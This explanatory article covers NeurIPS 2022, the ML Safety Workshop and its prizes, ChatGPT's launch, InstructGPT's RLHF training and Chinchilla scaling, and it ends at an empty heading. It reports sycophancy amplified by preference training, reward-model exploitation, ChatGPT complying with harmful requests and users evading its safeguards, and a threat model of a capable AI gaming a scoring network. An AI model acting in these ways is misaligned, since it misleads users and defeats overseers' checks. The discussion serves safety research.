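# NeurIPS 2022: the ML Safety Workshop, the Trojan Detection Challenge and the launch of ChatGPT

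## The two-week conference and the release of ChatGPT

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, is a yearly research conference on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by hand. The thirty-sixth meeting, in 2022, was held in New Orleans from 28 November to 3 December and online from 5 to 9 December. On Wednesday 30 November, OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released its chatbot ChatGPT on the web.

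ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network that can write and answer questions after being trained to predict the next piece of text. Some researchers at NeurIPS had come to discuss what could go wrong with systems of this kind. Much of their work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Some of them worry most about existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, which they think much more capable AI could pose. ML safety is a broader label that covers research on robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. An evening gathering in New Orleans and a workshop in the online week took their names from it.

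### How the conference works

Most of NeurIPS is devoted to papers. Researchers submit them months ahead, other researchers review them, and those whose papers are accepted stand beside posters in a large hall and explain their work to anyone who stops. The 2022 conference in New Orleans had six two-hour poster sessions from Tuesday to Thursday.

A workshop is a day of talks and posters on one subject, with its own organisers and its own, usually lighter, review. Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022), who ran the selection, accepted 63 of 106 workshop proposals, 48 for New Orleans on 2 and 3 December and 15 for the online Friday, 9 December. A competition sets a problem with common data and a scoring rule, and teams work on it for some months before the conference. A social is an evening gathering on almost any subject. NeurIPS (2022) asked only that socials last no more than three hours, and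 that year's included negotiation, space science and K-pop. People say "at NeurIPS" of all these events as well as the main conference, but a workshop paper has not been through the main conference's review.

The NeurIPS (2022) fact sheet lists 9,634 submissions and 2,905 accepted papers. It gives an acceptance rate of 20%, which must be a mistake, since those figures give 30%. The 2,905 probably includes some smaller streams. The NeurIPS blog lists 2,672 papers in the main track, 163 on datasets and benchmarks, and 69 from journals, which add up to 2,904. The acceptance rate for the main track alone is closer to 28%.

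The conference had 15,530 registrations, 9,560 for New Orleans and 5,970 for the online programme. VentureBeat (2022), a technology news site, reported rounder figures from the conference's leaders of over 10,000 in person and another 3,000 online. Neither set measures actual attendance, but the registration figures are exact. The conference drew 1,676 people in 2012 and 13,000 in 2019, the last time it met in person before the pandemic.

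In *Getting Ready for NeurIPS (1)*, the general chairs, Mohamed and Koyejo (2022), described the online week as a conference with its own events rather than a broadcast of the first week. The organisers assumed that hardly anyone can watch video all day, so they limited the paper sessions to two two-hour blocks, timed for different parts of the world. Authors gave one-minute talks and then took questions in small panels. Tutorials filled Monday and workshops filled Friday. The competitions had their own sessions, where winners explained their methods.

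The two largest safety events of NeurIPS 2022 belong to this online week, and they came after ChatGPT, not before it.

| Date | Event | Place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 28 November | AI Safety Unconference, 9 am to 4 pm | New Orleans, near the convention centre |
| Tuesday 29 November | ML Safety Social, 7 to 9 pm | New Orleans, convention centre, Room 394 |
| Wednesday 30 November | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | On the web |
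| Friday 2 and Saturday 3 December | In-person workshops | New Orleans |
| Monday 5 December | Online week begins, with tutorials | Online |
| Thursday 8 December | Trojan Detection Challenge session | Online |
| Friday 9 December | ML Safety Workshop | Online |

### Two small meetings in New Orleans

Orpheus Lummis and Mauricio Luduena organised the AI Safety Unconference, a meeting whose participants supplied the programme. Their partner was the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the following week's workshop and contest. The event was private and free, and the organisers took applications for up to 100 places. Participants could offer to lead a half-hour discussion or give a ten-minute talk. Discussions and one-on-one conversations filled the morning and afternoon, with the talks over lunch, and the proposed topics ranged from technical problems to governance. Nisan Stiennon, who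 paid for the event, also connected the safety researchers to the people who built ChatGPT, as first author of a 2020 paper on learning from human feedback that OpenAI (2022) cites in its announcement of the chatbot.

The organisers had held similar one-day events alongside NeurIPS in 2018 and 2019. For 2022 they had confirmations from people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and about ten universities and institutes. It is less clear how many of the 100 places they filled. They announced the event late, and at least one interested researcher told them so, then found that the only suitable flight had sold out.

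The ML Safety Social was part of the official programme. Krueger, Lummis and Clymer (2022), in *ML Safety NeurIPS Social*, invited anyone working on AI safety or curious about it to a "semi-structured" meetup. Their suggested topics included trust in advanced AI systems, concrete threat models, governance, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network). They also encouraged people to book one-on-one meetings through the conference app. The social was planned for conversation and left no papers or results to assess.

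The social ran from 7 to 9 pm on Tuesday 29 November, the night before ChatGPT came out. Trustworthy ML Resources' *NeurIPS 2022* (2022), a list of papers and events that volunteers could add to, has it on Wednesday 30 November from 1 to 3 am, and gives its times as Central Standard Time, the local time in New Orleans. The list has an open discussion on ethics review in the same slot, but NeurIPS announced that discussion for 7 pm on Tuesday. New Orleans is six hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in winter, so 7 pm there on the 29th is 1 am UTC on the 30th. Whoever entered the two socials evidently copied UTC times without converting them. Other entries are correct, such as a tutorial that NeurIPS scheduled for 13:00 UTC and the list has at 7 am.

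The ethics discussion was in Room 395, so anyone interested in both had to choose. Ethics took up much more of the week. Alice Oh, the lead programme chair, told VentureBeat that most of the invited speakers touched on the ethical and social effects of AI, including Alondra Nelson of the White House, who spoke about the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The only meetings devoted to alignment and existential risk were an evening session in a side room and a one-day event elsewhere for at most 100 people.

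### The launch

On the day ChatGPT launched, VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) reported rumours that details of GPT-4, the expected successor to OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, would come out at the conference in New Orleans. OpenAI instead announced text-davinci-003, an improved model in what it called the GPT-3.5 series, on the Monday. On the Wednesday it released ChatGPT, which was from the same series, was free and had a chat window.

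OpenAI had settled on the date only about two weeks earlier. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), which draws on interviews with four of the people responsible, describes the team's disagreements over the launch. Some wanted a narrower tool for meetings, writing or code. Others wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development, or at least for something more polished, since Meta had just withdrawn its science chatbot Galactica after it produced false research. Early use also gave little reason to hurry. About 50 friends and relatives had the prototype, and Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, remembered that roughly a tenth of them used it daily. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, pushed for an early release, and Schulman made the final decision. The team worked through Thanksgiving and spent much of the remaining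 time on red teaming, or attacking their own system to find out how it fails.

In its launch post, OpenAI called the release a "research preview" and said it wanted "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses". It presented this as a step in "iterative deployment", which meant releasing a system, watching what went wrong, and using the lessons for the next, more capable one. Users could report bad answers from the chat page and enter a contest for up to $500 in credits. OpenAI was most interested in harm that might arise in ordinary use and in risks it had not thought of.

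OpenAI acknowledged several faults in the post. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and it might fail on a question and then get it right after a slight rewording. It was wordy, partly because the people who rated answers during training preferred long ones. When a question was ambiguous, it usually guessed at the meaning instead of asking. It also sometimes complied with harmful requests. OpenAI explained that the false answers were hard to train away because the reinforcement stage of training had no source of truth to check answers against, and a model trained to be more cautious turned down questions it could have answered correctly.

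Inside the company few people expected much. Willison (2023), a software developer, reproduced on a blog a passage from The Atlantic's report on OpenAI of that November, according to which some employees ran a betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000. The Verge tells of a poll on the company's chat system, in which most guesses lay between 10,000 and 50,000 and one person's suggestion of a million struck the others as wildly optimistic. These may be two separate polls, or one that people remembered differently. Nobody disputes what happened next, which is that OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days. *The Batch*-style caution applies to that number

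*More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, in a newsletter for AI professionals, described ChatGPT's million users as people who had signed up, and someone who signs up may not come back.

The Atlantic also reports that the launch was so quiet that many employees outside the project did not notice it, including some whose job was safety. This matters more for safety than the bet does. But in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that "everybody at OpenAI" had sat down and tried to break the model, and that outside groups had done the same. Both accounts can be true if people tested the model without knowing when it would be released, but "everybody" is probably an exaggeration.

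### What people said that week

There is little evidence about the mood in New Orleans, and it is anecdotal. VentureBeat, writing about the first week, called ChatGPT "the talk of Twitter, if not NeurIPS", which could mean that the conference was talking about it too or that it wasn't. In the same article, Oh listed the fashionable subjects as large language models, image generators and reinforcement learning, and named no particular chatbot. Two years later The Verge wrote that ChatGPT had soon been the only thing anyone at NeurIPS could talk about, but that line appears among recollections by ChatGPT's makers, and hindsight may have exaggerated it.

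The reactions online are easier to date, though they come from people with large followings and aren't a representative sample of the field. VentureBeat (2023) collected some of them six months later. Elon Musk called ChatGPT "scary good". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, tried it on basic questions about information security in the first days of December and found most of the answers plausible but wrong. Narayanan worried that learners can't tell the good answers from the bad without already knowing the subject. OpenAI had put plausible but wrong answers first on its list of ChatGPT's faults. ChatGPT now had a million users, and on 10 December Altman warned that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important. Users also soon found ways round its safeguards.

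### Was it a surprise?

The technology behind ChatGPT mostly did not take the field by surprise, contrary to the common story. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year. Schulman said that the new model was not much better than its predecessors on standard benchmarks. Insiders can underrate their own work, but the public record supports Leike and Schulman. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT much as it trained InstructGPT, a model it released in January 2022 and whose paper was on the NeurIPS programme. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* (2022) compared it in launch week with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that learned from human feedback too and could also look things up on the internet. Google had LaMDA, which one of its own researchers, Blake Lemoine, had come to believe was sentient. The philosopher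 David Chalmers had opened the conference on the Monday evening with a lecture on whether large language models are sentient, so his audience already knew that such models could hold a conversation.

A smaller, technical surprise was the effect of adding conversations to the training data, which Fedus said had "a big positive impact". Schulman said that ChatGPT picked up more readily on what a user wanted, and that the user could correct it by going back and forth. Benchmarks at the time hardly measured these qualities.

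The public's response surprised OpenAI. Schulman had expected a following but not mainstream popularity, and Leike, asked months later what was driving it, said "we don't understand". The misjudgment mattered for safety because OpenAI had assessed the release by comparing the model with those already available. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that GPT-3.5 also produced the unwanted outputs they found, so the risk "felt fine" for a research preview. Schulman said that limited tests had shown the model to be somewhat more factual and safer than others. That reasoning holds if harm depends mainly on what a model can do, but is weaker if it also depends on how many people use the model and for what. Agarwal said afterwards that ChatGPT's popularity had made known problems critical.

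A defender of iterative deployment can reply that nobody would have learned this in a laboratory, and Leike said that it is very hard to foresee a system's real safety problems before it is in use. But the method assumes that a developer can choose the size of each step. OpenAI chose the model and the release date but not the number of users, which its staff underestimated by a factor of ten or more.

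According to The Verge, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users two months after its debut and 300 million weekly users by December 2024. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users.

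## InstructGPT and Chinchilla: two papers on training language models

Two papers on the NeurIPS programme explain much of how developers built models like ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's attempt to make a language model do what people ask. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) examines how large a model should be, and how much text it should learn from, when the computing budget is fixed. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested their answer with a model called Chinchilla.

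Both papers had been public since March 2022, so the field already knew their results before the conference. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*, Agarwal, Oh and colleagues (2022) named the Chinchilla paper one of 13 Outstanding Papers and said that it "sheds new light on the way the community thinks about scale". The programme listed it as *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, though the PDF in the proceedings keeps the title from March. Its poster session was on 30 November, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

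The papers concern different stages of training. Chinchilla is about pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. InstructGPT is about fine-tuning, the shorter training that comes afterwards.

### The three steps of InstructGPT

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, which is often not what the user wanted. When Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, but GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments, presumably because such assignments often come in lists on the web.

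OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers had already used RLHF on simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries, and OpenAI applied it to almost any request a customer might type.

First, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and had them write good answers to prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The training data had about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and the rest submitted by customers trying out earlier versions of the model.

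Next came the reward model, a second network that learns to score answers. For each of some 33,000 prompts a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the models, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, the gap is 2, and the model predicts an 88% chance that a person would choose the first. The loss is 0.13. If the contractor had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 2.13, and training would have changed the scores much more.

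In the last step the model answered about 31,000 prompts for which nobody had written or ranked anything. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. It maximised

r(x, y) − κ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this step began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and κ sets its strength. It is needed because the reward model is only an approximation of what people like. Without the penalty, the language model can find answers that score very well and that no person would want.

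Reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reversed most of the decline by mixing in some ordinary next-token training, though InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on a few tests. The final training run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed.

### What improved and what didn't

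In the best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network.) When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences. The test prompts came from users of early InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the result also held on prompts written for GPT-3.

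The gains in truthfulness are less clear. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but the results section describes "small but significant improvements". The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size, yet people preferred its answers, so human preference is an imperfect guide to truthfulness.

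When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training had made the model better at following instructions, including requests for toxic language. This is consistent with what the contractors were told, which was to put helpfulness first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. InstructGPT showed no improvement on two tests of social bias.

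In a section called "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the result was shaped by the contractors, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, by the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and by the customers who supplied the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI let in customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these were the right people to ask, and they thought it impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences at once.

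Even within this small group, two contractors ranked a pair of answers the same way only about 73% of the time, and to save money OpenAI usually had just one of them judge each comparison. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors in its training data 72% of the time, and those of new contractors 70% of the time. It therefore predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would, and better training could not have raised its accuracy much.

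### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT describes the same three steps with different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. For the reward model, it used conversations between trainers and the chatbot. It picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model with PPO and repeated the process several times. The post doesn't give the dataset sizes or the number of trainers, so outsiders can't compare the two efforts in the detail that the InstructGPT paper allows.

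### Agreeing with the user

InstructGPT had trouble with false premises. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Going along with a user's mistaken belief is now called sycophancy, and preference training can make it worse.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that, in preference data from the AI company Anthropic, people comparing answers were more likely to choose those that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a reward model trained on such data can learn to score agreement higher than correction. The exact best solution to the last step of RLHF is then to multiply the probability of every answer by e^(r/κ) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

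Suppose that a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time before this step, and that agreeing answers score one point higher than the others. With κ = 1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, so the model agrees 54% of the time. Halving the penalty to κ = 0.5 raises this to 76%. A modest bias in the scores can therefore have a large effect, which grows as the developer optimises harder. A model that never agreed with the claim would be unaffected, because its odds of agreeing are zero and multiplying them leaves them at zero. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every set-up.

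This has happened in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering to be reliable.

RLHF is not the only cause of sycophancy, however. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained already moved towards a wrong answer if the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and they moved further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. They rarely dropped an answer because the user objected to it. Every fine-tuned version did that more often than the pretrained model it came from, including versions that had learned only from demonstrations, so the reward model can't be the sole cause.

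Fine-tuning also made the models' answers firmer, which is a benefit. But when the user's objection named an alternative, most fine-tuned models changed firm answers about as often as shaky ones. All 13 versions had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear how far the result applies to the much larger models that most people use.

### Chinchilla and the computing budget

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, is roughly

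C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. On a fixed budget, then, doubling the size of the model means halving the text it learns from.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any increase in compute to make models larger. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 smaller models to check this advice, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes and recorded which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, for each of nine compute budgets, they varied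 the model size and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results.

| Estimate | Parameters, for ten times the compute | Tokens, for ten times the compute | Best size at Gopher's budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed sizes | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 67 billion |
| Fixed budgets | 3.1 times | 3.2 times | 63 billion |
| Fitted formula | 2.9 times | 3.5 times | 40 billion |
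| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | – |

By all three estimates, parameters and tokens should grow about equally. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement with the 2020 paper partly to the learning rate. This rate sets how much each training step changes the model, and developers lower it during training. Kaplan's team used one learning-rate schedule for every run, so their readings for short training came from the middle of a long schedule. This made training on less text look worse than it was and skewed the estimate of how fast the data should grow. Most of their models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

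The fitted formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives the constants in an appendix as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

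| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Cost of finite size (A/N^α) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Cost of finite data (B/D^β) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.03 to its predicted loss compared with Gopher's, while its extra text lowers it by 0.09. By this rule, Chinchilla used about 17% more compute than Gopher, although the paper treats the two budgets as equal. The difference hardly matters, since cutting Chinchilla's text to 1.2 trillion tokens to match Gopher's compute would add less than 0.01 to its predicted loss.

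The seemingly small difference of 0.05 came with a large improvement on tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% against Gopher's 60%. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in just four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. On TruthfulQA, without examples in the prompt, Chinchilla scored 43.6% against Gopher's 29.5%, so better pretraining can improve truthfulness even without human feedback.

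The prediction was bold, as the largest of the nine fixed budgets was nearly 200 times smaller than Gopher's. But only one comparison tested it at full scale, and Chinchilla had other advantages, including a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters). Tests on smaller models showed that these also helped, so they probably account for some of the 7.5-point gain on MMLU.

### The error in the third estimate

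The fitted formula disagreed with the other two estimates, and in 2024 an outside group traced the disagreement to a faulty fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the coloured dots in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. The published constants did not match the data. DeepMind's margin of error was also implausibly small, and would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error.

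The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They predict a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which is half the gap the published constants predicted, but they support the paper's main conclusion better. When a budget is split optimally, 1% more parameters and 1% more text should reduce the loss by the same amount. With the corrected constants, each would reduce Chinchilla's loss by about 0.0003. With the published constants, the extra text would reduce it 1.6 times as much as the extra parameters, and the formula recommended around 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula recommends about 20, the ratio DeepMind used.

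### Why developers now go past 20

Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but this ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train small models on far more text because these models are cheap to use.

According to the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size could match its loss by training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or just over 100 per parameter. Training would take 30% more compute, but the model would then need half as much compute for each token it processed. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have used less compute in total. A service with as many users as ChatGPT has today would process that many tokens in about a week if each user accounted for 2,000.

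### Loss in 2026

The loss in Chinchilla's formula is now at the centre of a debate about safety. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by this measure and use it in shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. (OpenAI measured it on its own code, so the values can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94.)

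Chinchilla's formula suggests the opposite. Each further increase in N and D reduces the loss by less, so steady growth in compute should bring slower and slower progress. Either OpenAI's compute grew very quickly, or the formula's constants changed because the company found better data or methods.

A pseudonymous forum user, gw (2026), suggested a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. This seems plausible, and it would mean the recent pace is partly temporary. The constants do change, though. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest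 runs used less than 1/50,000 of Chinchilla's compute, so the balance may be different at the scale of a leading laboratory.

Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, responded to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but pointed out that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

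## The ML Safety Workshop and its prizes

The Center for AI Safety, a new nonprofit in San Francisco, ran the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety online on Friday 9 December 2022. In *ML Safety*, a short biography and abstract, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned having recently finished a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. In a hiring notice, the forum user oliver z gave the Center's mission as "to promote safety and x-risk in the broader ML community", presumably meaning awareness of existential risk. The Center wanted most machine-learning researchers to know the arguments for risks from AI, and a good share of them to work on the problem. It did some research of its own and ran competitions, workshops, fellowships and summer programmes. The Center's *CAIS Field Building* also lists prizes for robustness papers at a computer-vision conference that year.

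A NeurIPS workshop suited this plan because it offered researchers something they already wanted, which was a place to present a paper.

### Organisers and programme

Hendrycks organised the workshop with Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, Nicholas Carlini of Google, and Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, who had supervised Hendrycks's doctorate. NeurIPS had accepted it for the online programme, whose workshops all met that Friday. The ML Safety Workshop ran from 9 am to 4 pm New Orleans time, with poster sessions in the morning and afternoon.

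The invited speakers Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh, all university researchers, also took part in a live panel. The NeurIPS video page for *Panel Discussion* (2022) gives the date as 2 December, the first day of the in-person workshops. That must be an error, since the NeurIPS schedule puts the whole workshop on the 9th. Bo Li also co-organised another online workshop, on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning, which overlapped with this one throughout.

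### Four areas of research

The workshop took its four subjects from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Three of the paper's four authors organised the workshop; the fourth was John Schulman of OpenAI.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, connected the four areas to a formula from safety engineering:

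Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact. A chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), stand far from towns (less exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (less vulnerability).

| Area | Aim | Example | Factor it mainly reduces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | Keep systems reliable under attack and in very unusual situations | An image classifier that still recognises a stop sign after someone has altered it to fool the classifier | Vulnerability |
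| Monitoring | Detect anomalies, misuse and functions that nobody intended | A detector that flags inputs unlike anything in the training data | Exposure |
| Alignment | Build models that represent human values and pursue them safely | An agent that plays an adventure game without killing or stealing for points | Hazard |
| Systemic safety | Use machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle AI | Software that helps defenders stop cyberattacks | All three |

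The scheme lists alignment as one of four parts of safety, so it could include people who had worked on robustness for years and had no particular view about human extinction.

### What the prizes paid for

The ML Safety Newsletter announced that the workshop was offering $100,000 in prizes, with a deadline of 30 September. Half was for the best papers, and half was for papers that discussed how their work could help reduce catastrophic or existential risks from AI. To win money from the second half, authors had to explain the connection adequately and engage with existing arguments about existential risk or with strategies for reducing it.

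In June, Hendrycks and Mazeika had published a questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", as a model for such an analysis. The prize announcements did not require entrants to use it. It has 15 questions, seven with written answers and eight with boxes to tick.

The first eight are about the long run and ask authors to explain how their work should reduce existential risk, which dangers it addresses directly, and which background factors it improves, such as the cost of adding safety features. Authors also describe a future scenario where the research could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. The boxes mark possible weaknesses, such as results that nobody has shown on leading models, or a method so costly that companies under competitive pressure would drop it.

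The next six questions are about the balance between safety and general capabilities. Authors explain why their work improves safety more than it makes AI more capable, and they must name a way it could speed up capabilities or make the danger arrive sooner. In the last question, they describe any remaining uncertainties.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for a well-known 2018 paper on adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to fool it. They argued that a future AI system may pursue a goal that another network scores. A powerful system would then behave like an attacker, searching for any flaw in the scoring network that earns a high score without doing what people want. They concluded that methods that make networks harder to fool could make such goals safer to pursue. They conceded that the small alterations in the 2018 paper might not resemble the flaws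 such a system would exploit, and ticked the box for competitive pressure because adversarial training lowers accuracy and costs more.

### Safety or capabilities?

The questions about balance depend on a claim that many alignment researchers would dispute. More capable models often score better on safety tests, but greater capability can make a model more dangerous as well as more reliable. Hendrycks and Mazeika concluded that researchers should measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety scores. They gave the example of anomaly detection, where more accurate image classifiers are usually better at noticing unfamiliar images. They recommended methods that improve detection while leaving accuracy about the same.

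By this standard, RLHF looks doubtful as safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika cited the InstructGPT paper as an example and argued that training on people's preferences about tasks can amount to making models more intelligent, since "users prefer smarter models". In RLHF's defense, InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3. But it was also better at following toxic instructions, and OpenAI used much the same method to make ChatGPT. Hendrycks and Mazeika seem to have been right that this work advanced both safety and capabilities.

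The usual objection is that some safety problems only appear in capable models, so safety researchers have to help build those models. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that plenty of neglected problems could be studied without them, and that safety researchers could wait for others to advance capabilities and then study the results. This is a good reply for a university group, but it is less useful to a company that will build the models anyway and has to decide how to train them.

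Measurement remained a problem. In later research of its own, the Center for AI Safety (2024) reported that most language model benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, correlate strongly with general capabilities and training compute.

### Should anyone pay for this?

The second $50,000 may have rewarded authors for finding a connection to existential risk, however weak. The sample sheet for adversarial training does little to ease this concern. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote it, in the first person, for a paper by other people that was already four years old. Authors who wanted a prize could supply a rationale just as easily.

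Their paper contains the partial reply that accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, such as a poor safety culture or alarms that operators have learned to ignore, so rewarding only research with a direct path to preventing a catastrophe would be a mistake. Authors must also argue against their own work in the sheet. This helps if the judges read those answers critically, though an author can always name a harmless drawback.

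The Center's own later estimates raise a different doubt about the workshop's value for money. They put its cost at $110,000, nearly all of it for prizes, and its benefit at 360 research years, each roughly a year of an average scientist's work on robustness. With $75,000 less in prizes, the workshop would still have produced 250 research years, so the extra $75,000 bought 110, about a fifth as much per dollar as the first $35,000. By the same estimates, even that was a better use of money than paying a scientist directly. But these figures depend on guesses about how much a workshop changes what people work on, and plausible guesses can differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

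### Was it the first?

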